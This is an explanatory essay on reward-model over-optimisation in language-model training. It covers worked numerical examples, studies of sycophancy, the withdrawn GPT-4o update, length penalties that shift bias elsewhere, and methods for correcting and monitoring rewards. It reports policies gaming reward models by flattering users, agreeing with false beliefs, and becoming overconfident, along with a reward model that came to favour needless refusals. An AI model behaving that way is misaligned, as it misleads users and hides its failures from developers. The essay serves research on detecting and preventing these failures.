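A reward model that scores a comforting falsehood as highly as a comforting truth does little damage if developers use it only to rank ordinary replies, because few comparisons will depend on the error and the model may be right about the rest. Training a policy against it is riskier, because the policy keeps shifting towards whatever raises the score, including replies that were too rare to affect any earlier test. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the replies levels off or falls. Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

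### A rare reply with a high score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible replies to one prompt. Each reply has a true quality and a spurious score, which stands for some feature that annotators happened to reward. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

| Reply | Starting share | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
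|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Gans doesn't specify what the replies say, but C could be one that calls the woman's cover letter outstanding and tells her to send it right away.

This reward model would pass most tests because it is wrong only about C, which the starting model rarely produces. If a tester draws two different replies from the starting model, they will be A and B 92% of the time, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. Across the starting model's replies, reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.88.

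Under the usual penalty for drift, a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the average quality at the start and its limit of 0.4 as β shrinks to zero. Applying the exp(r/β) formula to his numbers gives the averages in between.

| β | Share of reply C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
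| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Moderate training helps because it mainly replaces B with A. Once B has almost disappeared, the policy can raise its reward only by replacing A with C. Quality peaks when β is about 0.035, and below about 0.008 the policy is worse than before training. The reward improves at every step, so a developer who watched only the reward would not see the decline in quality.

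Yet the reward model scores C only 0.02 higher than A. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, that gap would mean that only 50.5% of annotators favoured C.

The same thing can happen without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. When n is 4, average quality rises to 0.844. When n is 100, the replies include at least one C 87% of the time, and a C always gets the highest score, so average quality falls to 0.466.

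Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reducing many values to one number makes different kinds of behaviour look equally good, and that training then finds the ones that are easiest to produce. This describes many failures well, but a single score isn't enough to cause them. Gans proves that if the reward equals true quality, training on it never lowers average quality, however small β is. The problem in his example arises because the reward puts a weight of 0.4 on something irrelevant and one reply has a lot of it.

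### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised replies against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the large model, treating its score as the true score.

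The true score rose at first and later fell. The researchers measured drift as the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's replies, a quantity known as the KL divergence. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fit the true score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a determines the early improvement in the true score, and b determines how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that score. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000.

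Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more preference data led to higher true scores. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly did better than chance. The team expected a larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, but the true scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked after almost the same amount of drift. The drift penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given amount of drift, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

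They attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after more words stop helping. Random error in the scores can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the score is then real, so quality still rises, but by less than the developer expects.

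The experiment's most important limitation is that its annotator is always right by definition, so the true score can't measure any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labels add another source of over-optimisation, for example when annotators choose replies that only appear to meet their wishes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with quality judged by GPT-4. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation. Correcting for length changed the relation between drift and win rate, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

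Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift a developer allows, the attainable gain grows roughly in line with:

√min(log M, K)

Comparisons provide information only about the kinds of reply that appear in them. Once the policy's drift, K, exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data provides no basis for ranking the policy's replies, and further drift risks over-optimisation. The rule also implies that extra data helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

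Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the labels. For the smallest reward model trained on those labels, the rule based on the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, and a rule based on log M itself accounted for 99.0%. The slow growth is therefore better established than its exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted replies that a model had already written, and left tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

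If annotators reward flattery, more comparisons will mostly help the reward model recognise flattery. Studying that problem requires real labels.

### Agreement, from the labels to the policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied one proxy, agreement with the user, at all three stages of training. They began with 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the annotators' choices.

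Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply annotators chose, though not always the best. Annotators also favoured truthful replies. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, so these annotators leaned towards replies that agreed with the user but didn't always choose them.

The 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that the regression hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues' features did much worse than a reward model on this dataset. This may be partly because they required concrete descriptions, whereas GPT-4 could apply words like "truthful" directly. GPT-4 also needed the user's message to judge agreement. If the requirement for concrete descriptions does explain some of the gap, the labels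 contain a good deal of information about values that is hard to express in neutral terms.

The researchers next tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison was uneven because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply. For the hardest misconceptions, though, the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

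Crowd workers had similar trouble. They tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the false beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes came from finding a false argument convincing, not from enjoying agreement with their own views. Collecting more labels from people who can't check the claims wouldn't remove the error.

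Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues first used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, which made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy repeated these misattributions more often, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must also have contributed.

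The same reward model chose less sycophantic replies when the conversation began with a request for truthful ones, so it evidently had information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. The team also instructed a policy to be sycophantic and had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies to the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the replies it picked were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

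### Higher approval with few more correct answers

A policy can get more approval without becoming much more useful, even when the reward model gives useful replies higher scores. Suppose the starting model is usually friendly but seldom points out that the certificate is missing. Training it against the reward model from the two-by-two test of the cover-letter replies, with β at 0.5, changes its replies as follows.

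| Reply | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, names the certificate | 2.1 | 5% | 18% |
| Attentive, misses it | 1.6 | 60% | 78% |
| Curt, names the certificate | 0.9 | 5% | 2% |
| Curt, misses it | 0.2 | 30% | 2% |

Attentive replies rise from 65% to 96% of the total. Replies that name the certificate rise only from 10% to 19%, so about four women in five would still send the faulty letter. If users judge mostly by tone, their ratings will improve a great deal.

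Harder optimisation would help here because the highest-scoring reply is also the best. With β at 0.1, the policy would name the certificate about 93% of the time. In Gans's example the highest-scoring reply is the worst, and harder optimisation ruins the policy. The reward rises in both cases, so a developer has to read what the policy writes to tell them apart. The formula also assumes a policy can move towards any reply equally easily, but friendly phrasing is probably easier to learn.

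### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began replacing the update with an earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, OpenAI says that one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to another passage in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in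 check".

A combined reward can go wrong in this way even if none of its parts gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The flattering reply scores higher overall once the thumbs signal makes up more than half of the total weight. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, without a controlled test of each change. The explanation is still plausible, because people often give a thumbs-up to a reply that pleases them before they know whether it was right.

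*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't detect the sycophancy before release. The company had told human testers to look at tone and style without mentioning sycophancy, though some of them reported that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of favourable results from A/B tests, in which some users got the new model and others the old one. Those results measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so they were hardly an independent check on it.

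OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a thumbs-up when the model praises an impulsive plan, act on the plan, and regret it a week later, when the rating is already in the training data.

Sharma and colleagues tested assistants from 2023, so their figures don't describe current assistants. Fein and colleagues' tests of reward models and Chi and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026, suggest that the pressure towards agreement remains. But these studies don't repeat the earlier tests, so they can't show whether assistants have become more or less sycophantic since 2023.

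### Where the collapse begins

When a trained assistant flatters people, the problem may come from the labels, the reward model or the policy, and each source leaves different signs. The most informative evidence comes from conflict pairs, in which one reply has more of the proxy and the other has more of the value the proxy is meant to measure.

| Where it begins | Sign | In the cover-letter case |
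|---|---|---|
| Labels | In conflict pairs, annotators choose the proxy, and people with more time or knowledge disagree with them | Annotators choose the warm reply that misses the certificate |
| Reward model | Annotators choose the value, but the reward model scores the proxy higher | Annotators choose the curt reply that names the certificate, but the warm one scores higher |
| Policy | The reward model ranks the starting model's replies well, but as training continues its scores rise while people's ratings of new replies stall or fall | The policy begins to call every letter outstanding, which the starting model almost never did |

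Sharma and colleagues found a partial version of the first sign, since annotators gave some weight to agreement and crowd workers misjudged hard cases. Using an ordinary public dataset, Wang, Donoway and Murfet found that a reward model did well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones, which is probably closer to the second. Gans's example shows the third, because his reward model has a fault that a test on the starting model's replies would rarely reveal.

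The distinction matters because the remedies differ. New labels from the same annotators won't help if those annotators miss the problem, and carefully relabelling old replies won't help much if the problem is in replies that nobody had seen before training. A developer should also run the same tests on the starting model. If it was already sycophantic, the reward may have failed to correct the sycophancy rather than caused it.

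The published evidence doesn't clearly show why GPT-4o became sycophantic. Users' ratings suggest a fault in the labels, but OpenAI also changed the weights of the different signals. That could produce a sycophantic policy even if every signal predicted its own labels perfectly.

### How much of the value is lost

Several kinds of experiment and at least one released product provide strong evidence that training against a reward can partly replace helpfulness with a proxy. Evidence that it can replace helpfulness completely is weak. Gao and colleagues' formulas imply an unlimited loss if optimisation continues forever, but developers normally stop long before that. In Sharma and colleagues' study, annotators and the reward model both gave truthfulness some weight, and selecting replies by the reward reduced two forms of sycophancy.

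*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that any single score is an incomplete proxy, so training can collapse onto whichever quality most affects the score. Its proof compares a balanced policy with one that improves a single quality at the expense of the rest, and assumes that the single score ranks the lopsided policy higher. A score that ranked the balanced policy higher would not reward sacrificing the other qualities.

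Their results also show that training against an ordinary reward model didn't make the model collapse into being good at only one thing, though it may have held the model back. They trained a Llama model this way, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's replies with its own. After a correction for length, the Llama model won 41.92% of comparisons, about the same as with direct preference optimisation (40.30%) but well below the 56.51% for the team's own method, which scores three dimensions of quality separately.

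Quality and the proxy reward often rise together at first, as they did in Gao and colleagues' runs. Aouad and colleagues found that the best attainable true score kept improving with more data. Because these gains come first, a developer who has seen reward and quality improve together may trust the reward just as the two begin to diverge.

A small average loss can also be concentrated on a few people. Most users of the updated GPT-4o were presumably asking about things like recipes and spreadsheets, where flattery is mainly annoying. But flattery could seriously harm someone who is angry with a relative or thinking of stopping a treatment, and that harm would hardly change an average over all conversations.

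### What to monitor during training

The best protection is to have people whose choices didn't train the reward model regularly judge the policy's latest replies. They need time and a way to check facts, since the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study lacked the knowledge and tools to catch persuasive errors. For advice and emotional support, it would also help to ask some users to judge the replies again after a few days. If the reward keeps rising but these judgements don't improve, the developer should stop training or go back to an earlier version of the policy.

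Reply length is easy to measure, and correcting for it can change how models compare. In Umer and colleagues' results, a model trained with an earlier method won 48.25% of comparisons before the correction, almost the same as the 48.33% for their best model. After the correction, the rates were 37.74% for the first model, whose replies were about 60% longer, and 56.51% for their best model.

Developers need to test for agreement separately, because ordinary quality ratings may not reveal it. Sharma and colleagues had assistants comment on the same argument twice, once after the user claimed to have written it and once after the user denied it. A developer could run the same test with the cover letter. The assistant might reasonably be gentler with the woman if she says she spent all weekend on it, but it should mention the certificate either way.

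Drift from the starting model can indicate that the policy is moving beyond the replies the reward model learned from, but no single amount of drift is safe in every case. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning drifts much further than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for another. Aouad and colleagues' rule suggests allowing more drift when there is more preference data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

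Umer and colleagues add a monitor to detect collapse more directly. It tracks how much the policy's replies to the same prompt differ on each of the three dimensions in their reward. If the differences were evenly spread at the start and 90% of them later fall on one dimension, training may be exploiting that dimension. This could also be a false alarm, since replies will differ less on accuracy if they have all become accurate. The dimensions can be interpreted only roughly, as contrasts such as factual accuracy against fluency, and none corresponds to care.

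Low drift doesn't rule out sycophancy, because the drift penalty does least to restrain habits that a model already has. To give Gans's reply C every time, a policy has to raise that reply's share from 2% to 100%, which is a drift of log 50, or about 3.9. If the starting model already flatters users in half of its replies, it can learn to flatter them every time with a drift of only log 2, or about 0.7.

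## Correcting the reward without moving the fault elsewhere

A developer who finds that her reward model overrates long replies can subtract points for length. Replies will get shorter, and on a fixed set of test pairs the score may stop depending on length. She still can't conclude that the reward has improved, because training may now raise the score through some other feature she isn't measuring. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift reward bias substitution.

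### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against one of Skywork's newer reward models. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the reply. The table gives averages over four runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reply (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
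| Accuracy, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, trivia in the model's own words | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model states | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the drop in trivia accuracy, since the model also got 56% right before training.

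The researchers think the penalty pushed the model towards confidence. Hedges add words, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping a hedge now raises the reward in two ways. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from extra wrong answers rather than bolder claims. The team didn't test whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence. The runs with the strongest penalty also varied a lot (the 95% interval for trivia accuracy is 29% to 52%), and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

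Sycophancy didn't change significantly, but another of the team's measurements suggests that it could. They collected 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Presumably it takes more words to explain why someone was at fault. A length penalty would then favour taking the poster's side, which is a worse fault in emotional support than wordiness.

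Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) report a much smaller example in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a Gemma model on preference labels from a reward model, once with a length penalty and once without. The penalty made replies 22% shorter but raised the average number of exclamation marks per reply from 0.50 to 0.66. They give no margin of error, so the increase may be due to chance. But an exclamation mark is about the shortest way to sound friendly, so a length penalty might well encourage its use.

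### When the fault moves

Substitution requires unwanted features that correlate with one another and partly predict quality. It also requires that the replies training produces differ from the replies a developer tests. A simplified version of the proof by Lamparth and colleagues shows how these conditions combine.

Suppose only quality matters, but a reward adds up a reply's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations and given a weight of 1. If the three are normally distributed in the starting model's replies and β is 1, training raises each feature by its own weight plus the other features' weights times their correlations with it. The developer then sets length's weight to zero. The table shows how far training raises confidence and quality before and after that correction, for two invented starting models. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in both.

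| Starting model | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Long replies are less confident (correlation −0.5) and better (+0.3) | 0.5, then 1.0 | 1.3, then 1.0 |
| Long replies are no less confident (0) and worse (−0.3) | 1.0, then 1.0 | 0.7, then 1.0 |

With the first starting model, the reward for length had been holding confidence down, because long replies were usually hedged. Removing that reward doubles the rise in confidence and lowers quality somewhat. With the second, the same correction works as intended. The reward model and the correction are identical in both rows, so any test that scores a fixed set of replies will give identical results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds even if the test has access to each reply's true quality. A developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and measure the result to tell the two cases apart.

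The researchers classify corrections by whether true quality rose and whether any other unwanted feature changed. They call it overcorrection if quality fell and no other unwanted feature changed, and substitution if quality failed to rise and another unwanted feature changed. Their definition counts a change in either direction, and in their proof's examples the second unwanted feature falls. A developer should therefore check whether a feature rose or fell before concluding that the fault has moved to it.

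They also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One correction estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. Across all replies to a set of general prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and best-of-n sampling compare replies to the same prompt, and among those the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. One Skywork model went from scoring longer replies mildly higher (+0.09) to scoring shorter ones higher (−0.23). When the corrected models were used to pick the best of several replies, the picks were worse than before for two of the five models and slightly better for two, on a measure that adjusts for length.

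The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes the direction in the reward model's internal state that represents length. This improved the choices of four of the five reward models and worsened those of the fifth, so a developer can't assume that a correction that worked on someone else's model will work on hers.

Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to rule out substitution. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the corrections failed. Fixed tests are still informative. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, ten reward models' accuracy on fixed pairs correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and at 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

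### Editing a trained reward model

The corrections that take the least work leave the training data unchanged. CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, instead changes the reward model's internal activations while it scores a reply. They used 500 benchmark examples to find neurons whose activity tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with its median. The rest of the network then receives the same signal about length and bold text for any two replies, provided that these neurons carry style and little else.

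CIRM has only a small effect on the reward model. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse reply has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. Correcting the second model by the typical score at each length raised its accuracy on hard pairs to 80.1% but cut its accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%. That correction largely replaced a preference for elaborate replies with a preference for plainer ones, a reversal that CIRM has the advantage of avoiding.

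Assistants trained on CIRM's labels did somewhat better. A Llama model's length-adjusted win rate, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with one reward model and from 37.8% to 39.5% with the other. Labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters achieved about the same (40.6%). With the second reward model, the preferred reply was the longer one in 63% of pairs both before and after the correction, so a weaker preference for length can't explain that model's gain.

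Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step, where the reward model multiplies its internal state by a list of weights to get a score. They first learn which direction in the internal state goes with each of several named attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, partly from replies rewritten to have more or less of it. If w is the list of weights and C is the direction for one attribute, the edited weights are:

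w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

When λ is 1, the score no longer changes along C. The team picks the λ that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a set limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies one or several of the top edits. It doesn't use labels from the new dataset.

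The version with several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and from about 33% to 51% on Arena votes where style and preference conflict. Style had misled the models on most of those votes, so even the large gain there only brought them to about the level of guessing. Results varied widely, with one model going from 20% to 56% and another only from 36% to 44%. When Liu and colleagues used a corrected reward to select replies and train policies, an AI judge found less padding and sycophancy at similar quality.

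The method has no labels for the new dataset, so when scores depend strongly on a listed attribute, it treats that as a reason to remove the attribute. This is usually right for sycophancy. But if a developer added warmth to the list and applied the method to conversations with bereaved people, it might remove warmth because the scores there depended on warmth most.

### Reweighting the training data

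*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, looks for the preference pairs that caused the bias. The team samples many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model. If the versions that fit a training pair better also do better on RM-Bench's hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve accuracy on the hard pairs. They make this estimate for about 74,500 training pairs, compute the weights that should raise accuracy on hard pairs while lowering it on easy ones, and train again with those weights. When a weight is negative, they swap the pair's labels.

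They tried a simple target, which distinguishes only easy, normal and hard pairs, and a detailed one, which also separates five kinds of request. The table shows the accuracy of a Gemma-based reward model, averaged over five runs.

| | Original | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Easy pairs | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Easy pairs, requests the assistant should answer but might refuse | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
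| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the reward model preferred refusals far too often. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently treating many of them as evidence that annotators prefer longer answers, although the model also learns from them that needless refusals are unhelpful. When the team restored these weights to 1, the loss on those requests shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on hard pairs remained.

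Among these methods, this is the best example of finding where a fault had gone. It also takes a lot of computation, since estimating the influence of every pair took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. When the team reused the weights on other models, the simple target raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points for a larger one, but the gain for a Llama model was only 2.8 points. The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

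### Keeping several rewards, or a readable one

Some methods do not rely on one corrected score. Umer and colleagues' General Preference Reinforcement Learning, for example, monitors three dimensions of quality, which could reveal a shift from one dimension to another. The monitor would be less likely to reveal that a policy had replaced one stock phrase with another within the same dimension.

Robust optimisation trains a policy to do well under the worst reward that is still consistent with the proxy. In the cover letter example, one imaginary reward model gives 2 points for warmth and the other gives 2 points for naming the missing certificate. Both fit the labels, so the policy's value is the lower of its two average scores.

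- If it always writes the attentive reply that misses the certificate, its value is 0.
- If it writes that reply half the time and the curt reply that names the certificate the other half, its value is 1.
- If it always writes the attentive reply that names the certificate, its value is 2.

The policy has no incentive to risk relying on warmth alone, but this protection depends on which rewards the developer considers possible. Neither of these two rewards accounts for the woman's deadline, so the policy would be just as warm if she had asked it to be blunt. If the developer added a reward that penalised warmth, the policy would tend to avoid kindness in general. Lamparth and colleagues point out that work of this kind evaluates whether the resulting policy is acceptable, but doesn't distinguish a correction that removes a fault from one that moves it elsewhere.

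A developer could also translate the preference model's inferences into plain language so that people can edit them. Suppose one inference is "people who are upset prefer replies that express sympathy". Someone who knows what sympathy is for might change it to "people who are upset prefer replies that respond to what is upsetting them". Of all these corrections, this one comes closest to stating what makes a reply good. It assumes that the sentence accurately describes what the model does, which may not be true even if the sentence is fluent, and that editing the sentence changes the scores as intended. Both assumptions need testing on pairs of replies that the old and new wording would rank differently.

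### Why care is harder to correct

Most of these methods treat style as noise, which is usually reasonable for bold text and paragraph breaks. But a response shows care partly through its tone, so a correction aimed at tone will remove some of what the reward should measure along with the superficial style.

In the two-by-two test, an attentive manner raised the reward model's score by an average of 1.3 points. Suppose 0.8 of that comes from friendly phrasing of any kind and 0.5 from responding to the woman's suspicion that she is the problem. The table adds a fifth reply, which puts "I'm sorry to hear that, job hunting can be tough" in front of the curt reply that names the certificate.

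| Reply | Original score | No credit for tone | No credit for friendly phrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, names the certificate | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Stock phrase, names the certificate | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attentive, misses it | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Curt, names the certificate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Curt, misses it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing all credit for tone fixes the original mistake, since the curt but useful reply now scores higher than the kind but useless one. But replies no longer earn credit for noticing her discouragement, and the best reply scores slightly lower than the curt one. The narrower correction fixes the same mistake and keeps the best reply ranked first.

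A weaker version of the broad correction, which removes 60% of the credit for tone, puts the four original replies in the right order. But the stock phrase then scores 1.22 and the attentive reply that names the certificate scores 1.32, so a policy would gain very little by learning to notice anything. This problem doesn't show up in the four original replies because none of them contains friendly phrasing without attention.

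Neither correction increases the reward for naming the certificate. With the starting shares and β from the earlier training example, the policy named the certificate in 19% of its replies. It would do so in 22% after the narrow correction and 26% after the broad one. Combining the narrow correction with one extra point for naming the certificate would raise the figure to 68%. Removing the reward for a proxy is often not enough, and labels or criteria that reward the missing substance are also needed.

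### A short procedure

1. Name the proxy as narrowly as possible. "Warmth" is too broad, but "stock phrases of sympathy" is narrow enough.

2. Write down which manner should still earn credit, and why. In this case it is responding to the woman's self-blame, because she may otherwise take a fault in one letter for a fault in herself. Then collect pairs that separate this from the stock phrase, including some where she is in a hurry and the shorter reply should win.

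3. Apply the correction at several strengths. Lamparth and colleagues suggest this as a way to tell two kinds of overcorrection apart. If a weaker correction improves the replies, the original one was merely too strong. If no strength does, the correction is probably removing something of value, and the developer should go back to the first step.

4. Optimise against the corrected reward, by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. Then measure the proxies that weren't corrected. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For care it makes sense to add refusals, praise and exclamation marks, and to check that replies still respond to what people fear. Whoever judges quality should again be independent of the reward.

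The developer should also compare the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β, so a correction that shrinks the scores makes the policy drift less. Some of the apparent improvement may then come from weaker training, which the developer could also get by raising β and leaving the reward uncorrected.

The retest checks only the features she measured. Another team audited the reward model used in the length experiment and found that it favoured replies with triple spaces between words and replies with made-up quotations attributed to a named official. People are unlikely to think of testing for either in advance, so someone should read a sample of the new replies in full.
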